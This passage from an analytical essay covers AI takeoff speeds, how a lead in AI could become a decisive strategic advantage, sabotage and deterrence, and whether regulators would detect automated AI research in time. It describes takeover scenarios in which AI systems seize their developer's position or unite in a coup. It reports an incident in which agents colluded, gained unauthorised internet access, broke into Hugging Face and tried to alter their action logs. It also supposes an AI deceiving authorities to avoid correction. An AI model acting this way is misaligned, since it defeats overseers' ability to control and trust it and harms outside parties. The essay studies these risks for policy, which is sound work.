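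Tadepalli also finds the reported uplift implausible. If AI made every Anthropic researcher seven times faster, the company should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best AI models. This assumes that research output grows with the square root of the number of researchers, so a sevenfold speedup is worth about 50 times the staff. OpenAI's researchers would give up 40% of staff for the best models, which on the same assumption implies that AI makes people only 1.3 times faster. At that level, AI assistance would speed up overall progress by only 10–12%.

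The OpenAI answers probably understate the total benefit of AI, though, because they compare against using an older model, GPT-5.2, rather than working without AI. Even if Tadepalli is right on both points, the two effects multiply to about 1.4, near the bottom of METR's range. Explaining a full doubling would require much more growth in experimental compute, or more help from AI than the OpenAI survey suggests.

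### Why the forecasts diverge

Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a Google DeepMind researcher who also worked on the 2024 estimates of *r*, discussed their disagreement in the interview *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Erdil said the disagreement is mainly about whether better AI can keep speeding up research with a fixed amount of compute and data. This is the question of whether *r* stays above 1 when only the workforce grows. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak for high confidence, and his median for full automation is 2040. If software can't sustain progress by itself, further progress depends on more chips and data, so a low *r* delays full automation and also slows progress afterward.

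In the forecasts, how much limited compute slows AI progress depends mostly on research taste. The AI Futures model assumes that extra coding ability helps less and less once experiments become the bottleneck, but an AI system with better taste can still learn more from each experiment. In August Lifland estimated that the best human researchers get about four times as much value from an experiment as the median researcher. How far AI can surpass the best researchers is a guess, and a fast takeoff in the model usually depends on that guess.

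Forecasters also disagree about what AI needs to learn before it can operate without people. Tadepalli points out that METR's evidence concerns AI research and does not show that a superhuman AI researcher would soon be better than experts at everything else. That might require data from other fields, which takes time to collect. Kokotajlo expects weaknesses such as AI's need for huge amounts of data to disappear quickly once research accelerates. They could disagree about this even if both accepted all the figures in METR's assessment.

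A forecaster could correctly predict the month of full automation and still be years off about superintelligence. Suppose full automation arrives in mid-2027, superintelligence then takes five doublings of research speed, and the first doubling takes six months. If each doubling takes 70% as long as the last, as in the original calculation for *AI 2027*, the five doublings take about 17 months and end in late 2028. If each takes 20% longer than the last, as in the median case of the same group's later model, assuming no further growth in compute, they take about 45 months and end in early 2031.

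## From a lead in AI to a decisive strategic advantage

The first developer to build superintelligence may not go unchallenged for long, because a rival could build its own a few months later. To achieve a decisive strategic advantage, one actor has to get superintelligence well before anyone else and use it to gain control of armies, governments and industries before the others catch up.

### Kokotajlo's argument

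Christiano has said that the future will be like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. Many people conclude from this that no single AI project will get far ahead, since none could out-invent the rest of the world. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, accepted Christiano's premise but gave at least a 30% chance that one project or AI could still gain a decisive advantage.

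The argument starts from military history. Kokotajlo claims that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest state could have conquered the entire world of 30 years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships, for example, made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. If technology advances 10 to 100 times faster, a much shorter lead should have the same effect:

30 years / 10 = 3 years

30 years / 100 = 0.3 years, or just under four months

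Technology companies fairly often have leads of this length.

A project can keep such a lead even if the rest of the world discovers far more in total. Every project can use public ideas as well as its own secret ones, so the project with the most secret ideas has the most to work with. Kokotajlo expected the leading companies to "go quiet" and live on money from investors or governments. Research would speed up, but leaks and spying would speed up much less, because the same kinds of people and institutions would still be involved. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and still needed four more years to build its own.

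The historical claim is open to doubt. An army depends on the industry and trade of its own time, so the German army of 1939 would soon have run short of fuel and spare parts in 1910. Kokotajlo, who is not a historian, called the whole argument an analogy and was not very confident in it.

### Ideas ahead and months ahead

Kokotajlo later found a more serious mistake and explained it in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. In the original argument, he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose the leader has 100 secret ideas and its closest rival discovers 100 ideas a year, so the leader is one year ahead. If research becomes ten times faster, the rival discovers the same 100 ideas in about five weeks. To stay a year ahead, the leader would need 1,000 secret ideas.

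The review compares two projects to identical cars that accelerate onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. This corresponds to every project keeping all its ideas secret. If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research instead, the effect is like a strong wind pushing both cars. The distance between them grows slightly, but the gap in seconds becomes much smaller.

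Kokotajlo still believed that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would be enough for a decisive strategic advantage, but had come to think that a project would struggle to keep such a lead while the whole field sped up, except at a company that did much of the important research itself. Kokotajlo thought a company doing 30% of that research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive advantage.

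One commenter asked whether a lead in ideas might matter more than a lead in time, and Kokotajlo agreed that it might. If so, a constant lead of a few months becomes more valuable as progress accelerates.

### What a three-month lead is worth

At today's pace, software quality doubles about every 4.5 months, so a developer with a three-month lead has software about 1.6 times as good as its rival's (2^(3/4.5) ≈ 1.6). If both developers instead follow the 17-month curve, with the follower always three months behind, the leader completes its ninth doubling in month 17. Its software is then 512 times as good as at the start, while the follower's is about 36 times as good, so the leader's software is about 14 times as good as the follower's. The table compares the leader's software with the follower's for three different leads.

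| Lead | At today's pace | In month 12 | In month 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 | 1.4 | 3 |
| 3 months | 1.6 | 2.5 | 14 |
| 6 months | 2.5 | 5 | 50 |

With equal numbers of chips, a leader 14 times ahead in software could run about 14 times as much AI labour. At today's pace, software takes about 17 months to improve that much, so the leader would be like a company with December 2026 software whose rivals still had July 2025 software. This would be a huge commercial advantage and a serious military one, but it wouldn't obviously amount to world domination. It might if those 17 months of progress took AI past an important threshold, such as becoming better than any human expert.

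The gap grows only if progress accelerates. With an *r* of 0.8, a three-month lead would amount to a factor of only about 1.15 after nine doublings.

A plateau would also limit the advantage. If software can't improve more than 512-fold, the leader stops there while the follower keeps improving. The gap shrinks from 14-fold to about eightfold after one month and threefold after two. It disappears after three months, so the leader has that long to use its advantage in a way that a rival can't undo.

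Theft could shrink the gap sooner. A follower that steals the leader's newest model and gets it running within a month is only one month behind, so the gap in month 17 is about threefold. The follower also catches up, though more gradually, if the leader publishes its research or employees take ideas to other companies.

Unequal compute can open a gap even without a head start. Suppose two developers start level, but each doubling takes the second one 25% longer because it has fewer chips for its AI researchers. When the first completes nine doublings, the second is about 18-fold behind. In the growth equation, 15–20% fewer chips would be enough to cause this. A follower with more chips could likewise overtake the leader. If the leader is 14-fold ahead in software and has three times as many chips, it can run about 42 times as much AI labour. The threefold difference in chips remains after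 the software gap has closed.

### How close the competitors are

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, show how quickly new capabilities spread. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) checks how long before 3 December a public closed model had first reached the scores that the best open models had on that date. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind. Kimi had been 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November, so these figures depend a good deal on release dates.

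Epoch AI found that the gap has averaged four months, or 8 points on its index, since January 2026. At the 15 points a year it measured after 2024, 8 points would have taken more than six months. This fits Kokotajlo's correction, since the same gap in points amounts to fewer months when everyone progresses faster.

The leading companies seem to be even closer together. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) gives the October scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55, and the best models from OpenAI and Google scored 53. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.1, which also scored 53, only weeks before Opus 5.5. This suggests that Anthropic's lead over OpenAI and Google was a matter of weeks.

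Public scores may understate the gaps, though. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found that open models trailed by four to six months on those with public questions but by eight to ten months on those with private ones. Developers can tune their models to public questions, even unintentionally.

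Some of the followers' speed may come from copying. Developers can train a model on a better model's answers, a method called distillation. The Chinese commentary *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026) describes how Anthropic strengthened its defences against distillation and Chinese developers then released no flagship model for about two months. Some observers concluded that Chinese progress had depended on copying. Kimi K3.1 Pro then came close to the American models despite the defences. This is evidence that Chinese progress didn't depend entirely on copying, but one model can't show how much copying had helped before.

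A company that stops releasing its best models also stops rivals from distilling them. Rivals could still steal the models or rediscover the ideas behind them. *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), points out that British intelligence discovered public-key cryptography years before other researchers published it. Capable AI might find such technical secrets without spying, which would make them harder to keep.

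Having more compute has not yet produced a growing lead. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), Nathan Lambert is surprised that the best closed models have not pulled further ahead of open ones, given how much more compute the closed developers have. This could change once AI does most of the research, because more compute would then mean more researchers as well as more experiments.

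### From better software to power

It is unclear how large an advantage would be decisive. A commenter on Kokotajlo's review suggested, as an upper bound, that an AI system with resources worth more than half of world output could probably win by military force alone. A much smaller advantage might be enough in the right circumstances, as it was for the Spanish conquistadors.

Cyber operations are probably the fastest route, because they need no new factories and attacks can spread within hours. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM 5.3, an open model, turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six versions before users had received the fixes. Each attack cost roughly $1,000. AI can speed up defence too, but Chan and colleagues note that defenders' organisations may slow them down. For example, a hospital can't restart all its computers the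 moment a fix is ready.

This example also shows that hacking skills spread unevenly. Moonshot deliberately reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to write working attacks before releasing it (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Followers could therefore be three months behind in general ability and further behind in hacking.

Cyberattacks alone are unlikely to give anyone lasting control of a large country, because the victims can repair their systems and retaliate with military force. An attacker could gain more by using them to steal or disable rival AI projects, which would lengthen a short lead.

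Persuasion doesn't need factories either. Chan and colleagues mention that people with privileged or secret access to the best AI could use it to target and persuade important decision-makers. How long this takes depends on whom they need to persuade. Winning over a few officials might take weeks, while gaining control of a legislature usually means waiting for elections. An openly hostile state would find it hard to persuade its enemy's generals, however good its arguments, so persuasion suits someone inside a country better than a foreign power.

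Weapons research could shift the balance between states, and Pruet and colleagues give missile submarines as an example. These submarines protect a country's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack because they are hard to find. If AI made research on undersea sensing ten times faster from 2030, the field would make a century of progress by 2040. The last of the 12 Columbia-class submarines that the United States plans to build would then be out of date before its first deployment.

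But to use a discovery against submarines, the leader would have to manufacture sensors, place them across the oceans and connect them to weapons, all before its rivals noticed and changed their forces. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed, thinks AI's military effect depends mainly on how well a country's armed forces absorb it.

Better planning might help with existing weapons. Pruet and colleagues describe traps that look attractive for several moves and turn out badly later. A side that can plan only five moves ahead would walk into a trap that closes on the sixth, but could avoid it by planning one move further. A small improvement in planning could therefore make a sudden difference, at least until the opponent gets the same AI or stops trusting attractive openings.

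Robots and factories would give the leader the most lasting advantage, but they would probably take the longest to build. If robots build more robots and their number doubles every year, a thousandfold increase takes ten years. Doubling every three months would shorten that to two and a half years, but mines, power plants and machine tools would have to expand almost as quickly. A state with a large industry could save several doublings by converting existing factories.

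A three-month lead would be long enough for a cyber campaign and perhaps for a political takeover, but hardly for rearmament. To win through weapons or industry, the leader would have to stay ahead for years, slow its rivals down or have much more compute. A takeover within months would therefore have to rely mainly on cyber or political means.

### Four years with the only atomic bombs

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949. That lead was longer than any AI developer has today, and the weapon could destroy a city, but the United States did not come to dominate the world. The Soviet Union consolidated its hold on eastern Europe in those years and blockaded West Berlin in 1948.

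One reason, raised in Grace's reading group, is that a few bombs would not have crippled the Soviet Union. The discussion of Kokotajlo's review distinguishes a "tall" advantage, which is overwhelming in one capability, from a "broad" one, which covers many. The atomic monopoly was tall, and having a bomb did not speed up work on the next one. The lead in AI could be broader, because the same system could help with intelligence, weapons, logistics and further AI research.

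The other reason is that American leaders chose not to start a preventive war. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) recall in *Superintelligence Strategy* that the British philosopher Bertrand Russell argued for a preventive strike before the Soviet Union had the bomb. Because nobody tried such a strike, we can't be certain that the American monopoly wasn't decisive. As Kokotajlo notes, an actor with a decisive advantage may be too cautious or too ethical to use it.

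By Kokotajlo's scaling, the four years of the atomic monopoly correspond to roughly two weeks to five months in a world that changes 10 to 100 times faster. If that monopoly was not decisive, an AI lead of three months might not be either, unless it is broad enough to make up for being short. Three months at those speeds correspond to between 2.5 and 25 years, which is less than the 30 years that the original argument requires.

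### Nuclear weapons against superintelligence

Several states now have nuclear weapons, so a would-be conqueror faces a much harder task than the United States did in 1945. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang distinguish military dominance below the nuclear level from a strategic monopoly, in which a state can also neutralise its rivals' nuclear weapons. A leader with only sub-nuclear dominance might win every conventional battle and still not dare to conquer a nuclear power, so only a strategic monopoly would clearly meet Bostrom's definition.

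In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney doubt that superintelligence would lead to a monopoly of this kind. They expect that rivals could protect their nuclear forces from AI-assisted attacks well enough to retaliate. They also think the gap between the United States and China may stay small, partly because China could probably steal an American model if it wanted to.

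*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), by Hendrycks and Khoja of the Center for AI Safety, argues that a state whose AI systems do all its AI research could leap ahead of rivals that were only months behind. That state could then develop one weapon after another, such as much better missile defences, faster than others could respond. This is possible if AI progress accelerates, but missile defence must stop nearly every warhead to be worth relying on, and a state can't safely test it against a full attack. The leading state might therefore hesitate to trust its new weapons even if they worked.

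### Sabotage before the lead becomes decisive

Rivals may also try to stop a leader before it gets that far. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. They expect any state that makes an aggressive bid for sole control of superintelligence to face preventive sabotage, from covert interference with its training runs to physical attacks on its data centres. If the major powers all know this, they have little to gain from making such a bid.

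A weaker nation's incentive to attack the leader in AI depends on how sudden the gains from AI are. Pruet and colleagues describe a leading nation and one that is permanently behind. The weaker nation loses more from attacking than from waiting if the gains come gradually, but attacking may look less risky than waiting if the gains could quickly give the leader a decisive advantage.

A simple calculation shows how uncertainty affects the choice. Let *p* be the chance that the leader's project ends in domination, *q* the chance that sabotage prevents it, *L* the loss from domination and *W* the expected cost of the conflict that sabotage may start. Sabotage is then worthwhile for the weaker side if

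*p* × *q* × *L* > *W*

If the conflict would be 30% as bad as domination and sabotage works half the time, the probability *p* of decisive superintelligence must be above 60% to justify sabotage. A government that thinks decisive superintelligence is possible but less likely than that would wait, and it might wait too long.

Wildeford and Delaney point out several differences from nuclear deterrence. A missile launch crosses an obvious line, but AI progress consists of many small steps, none of which clearly justifies an attack. Rivals may not see the progress or understand its importance. Sabotage may only delay a project, because the developer can rebuild a data centre or move the work elsewhere. Sabotage could also start a war, since America's 2018 nuclear policy left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack.

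Hendrycks and Khoja reply that fully automated AI research by a huge number of AI systems would be a clear enough line. They add that sabotage doesn't require secure retaliation or proof of who attacked, because it is meant to stop a project rather than punish one. Large data centres have fragile supply chains and give off so much heat that developers can't easily hide them underground. These are good reasons to think that a state could disrupt today's projects, but it is less certain that it would do so in time.

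Timing is one of the main disagreements. Hendrycks and Khoja cite a critic, David Abecassis, who thinks automated research could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too quickly for rivals to act. They answer that most projections give months to years. The same projections weaken the case for an unstoppable leader, since a 17-month takeoff gives other states time to attack, steal or negotiate. But those states must first know that a takeoff is under way, and AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than the deterrence proposal assumes. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* likewise treats rivals' ability to monitor and interrupt progress as a basic condition for deterrence.

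Deterrence could also fail even if everyone understands it. Hendrycks and Khoja quote researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, who argue that a state loses about as much by stopping its project as by having a rival sabotage it, so it might as well continue and hope the threat is a bluff. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) concludes that deterrence would probably slow AI development but not stop it permanently. If developers protected their projects well against hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, which would make any crisis much more dangerous.

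Defence and the spread of AI to other countries are less risky ways to limit a leader's power, but defence won't always keep up. Chan and colleagues compare viruses, which spread by themselves, with vaccines, which people have to manufacture and give to one patient at a time. AI could speed up the design of both and still leave defenders further behind. In other areas, AI may help defenders more, and a lead there would do little for an attacker.

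### A state, a company, a small group or an AI system

A state is the most plausible winner of an open conflict, because it already has an army, territory and industry. Kokotajlo's review quotes Christiano as agreeing that a major power could pull ahead in technology and eventually win a war easily, and that this would take less time as progress accelerated. The two disagreed about smaller actors.

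A company that leads in AI has no army, and its government can seize its data centres, arrest its managers or cut off its electricity. Kokotajlo imagined a company gaining control of the government through AI-assisted lobbying, activism and some dirty tricks, rather than fighting the United States. The company wouldn't need to be stronger than the rest of the world at first, because it could use the state's power once it controlled the state.

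A small group inside a government or company could also seek a decisive strategic advantage. It would have to overcome the people and institutions that constrain it, which may be much easier than defeating a foreign power. Rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and police to carry out their orders, and these people can refuse. Chan and colleagues warn that automating important state functions could reduce the number of people whose cooperation a takeover requires. That danger depends more on who controls the AI systems within a country than on the country's lead over others, so a group could succeed even if other countries had equally good AI.

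An AI system might take over its developer's advantage in a similar way, since it already runs on the developer's chips and may do most of the developer's research. Kokotajlo usually imagined AI systems taking control of the company before the company took control of the government. In a comment under the review, Kokotajlo also described powerful AI systems uniting to overthrow the existing order, much like a coup. A close race between developers would not prevent this, because the systems of several developers might cooperate.

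AI systems have already cooperated on a small scale against their developer's instructions. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents were supposed to complete cybersecurity tests separately. According to Chan and colleagues, they coordinated through an improvised message board, gained unauthorised internet access and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also tried to alter the records of their actions. This was very far from taking over a state, but it did not require a three-month lead over any other AI system.

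## Whether anyone would recognise it in time

Sabotage, theft and negotiation can limit a leader's power only if others notice the takeoff while they can still affect it. A decisive strategic advantage is hard to observe because Bostrom defines it by what its holder could do. Strictly speaking, only a successful takeover would prove that someone had one.

Governments and rivals can act without proof, but they need enough warning, and they could fail to get it in three ways. Companies might keep their best systems secret, the people who have the data might not be able to tell what it means, or everyone might understand the situation too late to change it. More disclosure would help against secrecy, but it wouldn't make ambiguous data easier to interpret or give anyone more time.

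### What outsiders can see

A company that automates its research will use its best system internally before selling it, and might never sell it. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that internal systems often have fewer safeguards than public ones and may be able to change the company's code or launch training runs. Customers, researchers, journalists and competitors can examine a model only once it is released, so until then regulators depend on what the company tells them.

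In the United States, the main rules come from the states. The California Legislature's *SB 53*, a 2025 law on the most capable AI models, requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. They do this every quarter. Kwon and Casper find several gaps:

- The state receives summaries, not the underlying test results, and has no independent way to check them.
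- Developers must review their risk assessments before they use a model "extensively" inside the company, but the law doesn't define the word.
- Developers decide for themselves which changes to a model are large enough to disclose. A company could assess a system in January, retrain it a little every day and have a much more capable system by March, without any single change that it considers worth reporting.

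The public learns even less. According to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, amendments removed risk assessments of internal models from the public disclosure requirements and made the summaries confidential. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

New York's RAISE Act has nearly the same rules on internal use. It also makes large developers register with the state and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. It does not take effect until 1 January 2027, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the regulator may add reporting requirements, so it could perhaps ask about automated research without a new law. Legislators dropped an earlier plan to make developers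 hire outside auditors. Illinois has a similar law, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports.

The European Union's code of practice requires companies that sign it to assess the most serious risks before release as well as after, and to report serious incidents even if they never release the model. However, they must give regulators a detailed report on a model only when they put it on the market. For a purely internal model, regulators mostly get a general description of the company's safety procedures. Kwon and Casper think one could read the EU's AI Act as treating many internal models as if they were on the market, but the limits of these provisions are untested.

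These rules mainly cover catastrophic risk, not the pace of research. Chan and colleagues write that current reporting rules either don't adequately cover the use of AI for internal research or don't specify which indicators companies must report. A company could therefore truthfully report a low risk of catastrophe while its research sped up a great deal. Something like this may already have happened, since METR thought Anthropic's models of July 2026 posed a low risk but might have crossed the company's early warning threshold for acceleration.

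Employees could fill some of these gaps. But California's whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and the amendments removed contractors. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late changes left fewer people eligible and weakened the safeguards critics had wanted. An engineer who noticed that the time between new models was shrinking rapidly might not qualify for protection.

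### Data that insiders can't interpret

A company that has the data may still draw conclusions the data don't support. In February 2026 Anthropic argued in a risk report that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR reviewed the argument in May, with access to some non-public material, and found that the evidence did not adequately support it. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how its staff used the model. METR criticised the survey's small sample, wording and coarse answer options, and noted that earlier research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". In its argument, it overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate AI research before fully automating it.

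METR agreed with the conclusion anyway, because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release. In METR's own tests, the model seemed unable to do research in key fields by itself, and nobody had publicly reported that it could. The lack of such reports is reassuring only because the public could use the model, and it would offer no reassurance about a model used only inside the company.

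Even perfect measurements might not show whether an explosion was under way. Ord points out that whether capability becomes infinite depends on how progress behaves at every level of capability, and a company can measure only the levels it has reached. Suppose progress has followed d*A*/d*t* = *A*² while *A* grew from 1 to 100. If it keeps following this equation, *A* soon becomes infinite. If it follows d*A*/d*t* = 100*A* from then on, *A* grows only exponentially. The data up to *A* = 100 are the same in both cases. Similarly, steady exponential growth could turn into an explosion at a level that nobody has reached yet.

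A rising growth rate doesn't show whether capability is on course to become infinite by some finite date. Ord gives the example of an AI system whose capability grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. On the economists' equation, this looks like growth towards infinity. But if the growth rate keeps rising by ten percentage points a month, capability stays finite at every date. It would still grow about 310-fold in the first year, so the distinction would be of little help to a government trying to keep up.

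A single measurement can still be useful. Ord thinks strong returns over some range of capability are evidence for an explosion and weak returns are evidence against one. He would also look at whether the returns are rising or falling, and how far and how quickly developers can shorten the generation time. But measurements of intelligence are rough, and small differences near a threshold lead to completely different outcomes. The estimate of how much each point on the Epoch index adds to research productivity has this problem, because its central value lies within the range of plausible thresholds.

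Whether progress seems to accelerate can also depend on the scale. Chess strength is usually measured in Elo points, and a gain of 400 points multiplies the odds of beating a given opponent by ten. A program that gains 100 points every year improves at a constant rate on the Elo scale, while its odds of beating that opponent grow by 78% a year. Both descriptions are correct, so a company could choose the scale that made its progress look calmer or more exciting.

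*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes that Anthropic and OpenAI publish many measures of automation, such as productivity and the success rates of agents, but neither has proposed values at which these measures would trigger limits. Anthropic's policy has a threshold for the overall pace of progress, but people disagree about whether the company has crossed it. OpenAI expects overall progress to rise more slowly than its measures of what researchers and agents do, so a steep rise in those measures wouldn't necessarily mean an equally steep rise in overall progress.

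### Between two quarterly reports

Suppose a regulator got the right number every three months, without delay, from a developer on the 17-month curve. The table shows the average pace in the quarter before each report, where 1 is the starting pace of one doubling every 4.5 months. For comparison, it includes a developer whose progress fades because *r* is 0.8.

| Report at the end of | Pace if *r* is 1.39 | Pace if *r* is 0.8 | Time left until the ninth doubling, if *r* is 1.39 |
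|---|---|---|---|
| Month 3 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 14 months |
| Month 6 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 11 months |
| Month 9 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 8 months |
| Month 12 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 5 months |
| Month 15 | 3.2 | 0.7 | 2 months |
| Month 18 | 8.8 | 0.7 | none |

The reports in months 3 and 6 would hardly distinguish the two developers. With perfect measurements, the difference would be clear by month 9 or 12. But METR's estimates of Anthropic's recent acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analysed the data, so a true doubling of the pace in month 12 could look like almost no change. A cautious regulator might wait for the next report, in month 15, which would leave about two months. METR's team spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, so a similar team starting in month 15 would not finish until after the ninth doubling.

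The pace reaches ten times its starting value just before month 17, and the curve goes vertical less than two months later. If a report came out just before the pace reached that level, the next one would be due more than a month after the curve had gone vertical.

Real progress would fall behind the curve before that, but this might not give governments much more warning. If every doubling took at least a month, the ninth would come only about a month later than on the original curve. Later doublings would take much longer than the equation predicts, so governments would gain most of their extra time after the software had improved 512-fold.

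Tying reports to progress instead of the calendar would help. The EU code partly does this by requiring new evaluations when a company makes large enough changes to a model's compute or tools. If a developer had to report every doubling of software quality, the first three reports would come after about 4.5, 8 and 10.5 months, and the final two reports of the series would be about two weeks apart. A regulator would by then have to read and act on each report within days, and would still depend on the developer to measure the doublings.

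### The point of no return

People could also see an acceleration and still act too late, especially if they wait for it to show up in the economy. Kokotajlo's *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020) argues that the important date is the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. This would probably be a period rather than a single day, and it could come well before any takeover, for example when a company deploys a dangerous system or finishes training it, or even years earlier.

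Faster economic growth and the point of no return would both result from advances in AI. But they might depend on different abilities, and each would follow those abilities after a different delay. Kokotajlo sees several reasons why the point of no return might come first:

- An AI system that costs a million dollars a day to run could be worth the money as a secret adviser to a political faction. To replace large numbers of workers, AI has to be cheaper than they are.
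- Faster growth requires new products, robots and factories, and established firms may resist them. A political or military takeover can take less time. Cortés needed two years to conquer Mexico.
- An AI system that wants to avoid correction might only have to convince the authorities that its safety measures work and that the critics are paranoid. Many respected people would probably be saying so already.
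- Rival powers might keep their best AI secret instead of selling it, so its effects would barely appear in output.

Kokotajlo compares a decisive strategic advantage from AI with European colonialism. By 1700 European states ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies and dominated the oceans, and other societies had little chance of reversing this. World output was still growing roughly as it had since antiquity, and growth picked up noticeably only around 1850. Anyone relying on output to detect European domination would have recognised it at least 150 years late.

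The comparison is good evidence against using economic output as the warning sign. It is much weaker evidence that people would miss a takeover altogether, because the colonised could see ships, forts and armies. Kokotajlo warns against relying heavily on such analogies and doesn't claim that the point of no return must come before growth speeds up. It could also come at the same time or years later.

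One of Kokotajlo's scenarios shows that economic output can be a poor guide to whether an AI is about to gain a decisive advantage. A government takes over all the country's major computing centres and, together with a leading company, builds a human-level AI that costs $10,000 for each hour of thought. The AI is too expensive to change the economy much, but it soon neutralises its opponents. Output later grows gradually enough to meet Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff. People watching output would get no warning, but cloud customers would surely notice if the government took over every large data centre.

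In another scenario, the new technologies take years to affect output, but everyone is already alarmed because weaker AI systems are very profitable and research is visibly accelerating. Output would then be misleading, and profits and the pace of research would be better guides. Kokotajlo would therefore judge the speed of a takeoff by what happens before the point of no return: whether smaller failures give people something to learn from, whether people are worried about AI, whether many projects are close to the frontier, and how strange the world has become.

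An early signal helps only if there is enough time to respond. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a final version in March 2026, and the law takes effect in January 2027. A legislature that started on the first day of the 17-month curve and moved at this speed would have its law in force after about a year, when the pace had doubled. Chan and colleagues therefore want governments to prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence comes in. They suggest emergency plans, exercises that simulate an intelligence explosion and ways to pause particular research workloads in data centres.

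### Signs that would be hard to hide

A developer approaching a decisive advantage would find it hard to avoid notice. It would need huge data centres, which take years to build and are easy to find. Its revenue would probably have grown enormously, thousands of people would know something about its work, and its earlier models would be in public use. Rivals would have similar systems a few months later. On this view, a decisive advantage could go unrecognised until afterwards only if many people missed many signs at once.

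This argument is strong for the years before full automation but weaker for a software intelligence explosion, because some of the signs are little help in judging the timing. Chip purchases show who could run millions of AI researchers, but the explosion would use chips that the company already had, so outsiders would have to notice that the company was using them differently. If it moved chips from customers to research, for example, it would have to raise prices or limit access, and customers would complain. Low revenue growth wouldn't be reassuring, since a company might earn less because it had stopped selling its best model.

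Staff numbers are also an ambiguous sign of automation. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) notes that outsiders can estimate headcounts and hiring from public sources such as LinkedIn. Falling headcounts could be a sign of automation, since a small number of researchers with AI might eventually do most of the work. But until AI can do everything, it may make each person more valuable, so companies could keep hiring until automation was nearly complete.

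Public models show roughly what a developer could do a few months earlier. This is good enough while progress is steady. But late on the 17-month curve, a public model only three months behind the internal one would give people a badly outdated idea of what the company's AI could do.

The public discussion in 2026 already gives governments a general warning. Anthropic and OpenAI publish figures on how much of their research AI does, well-known researchers have asked governments to prepare, and METR's November assessment found that the pace of progress at Anthropic had probably doubled. But METR detected that change about a year after it began, even though Anthropic had invited it in. Governments also can't work out from a general warning when to act. Officials who hear for several years that an explosion may be near could find it harder to recognise when it starts.

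### Measurements that would separate months from years

Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose 14 measures of how far companies have automated AI research and how well people still oversee it. Most are already feasible, though some would require new software or careful experiments. Ord suggests that governments could also require leading companies to report their generation times, particularly for pretraining and reinforcement learning. The table lists, for some of these measures, the results that would support each timescale.

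| Measure | Result that would point to months | Result that would point to years |
|---|---|---|
| Compute needed to reach a fixed score | Each halving takes less time than the last, with no faster growth in research compute | Halvings take as long as before, or longer |
| Research by AI alone, compared with mixed teams | AI alone does as well, including at choosing problems | People still improve the results |
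| How researchers spend their time | The share of the work that needs people keeps shrinking | The same few tasks still need people and hold up the rest |
| How companies divide their compute | Progress speeds up even as AI researchers take chips from experiments | More AI researchers add little without more chips for experiments |
| Generation time | Rounds shrink to weeks and still bring large gains | Rounds still take months, or short ones bring little |
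| AI's role in major decisions | AI systems plan and launch large training runs, with good results | People still make these decisions, or have to correct the AI's |

No single indicator would be convincing. Compute efficiency, for example, doesn't show whether an improvement came from AI, better data or larger training runs. It also measures how much compute developers need to reach an old score, which can keep falling while the best possible score stays the same. AI systems might make more of the major decisions only because managers are careless. If the time it takes for compute requirements to halve, the time between model generations and the share of work that needs people all fell for several quarters in a row, it would be much harder to find an innocent explanation.

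Chan and colleagues would add figures on how companies divide their research spending between people, compute for experiments and compute for running AI researchers. Economists mostly guess these figures when they estimate *r*. A company could provide them without revealing any algorithms, although competitors might learn something about its strategy.

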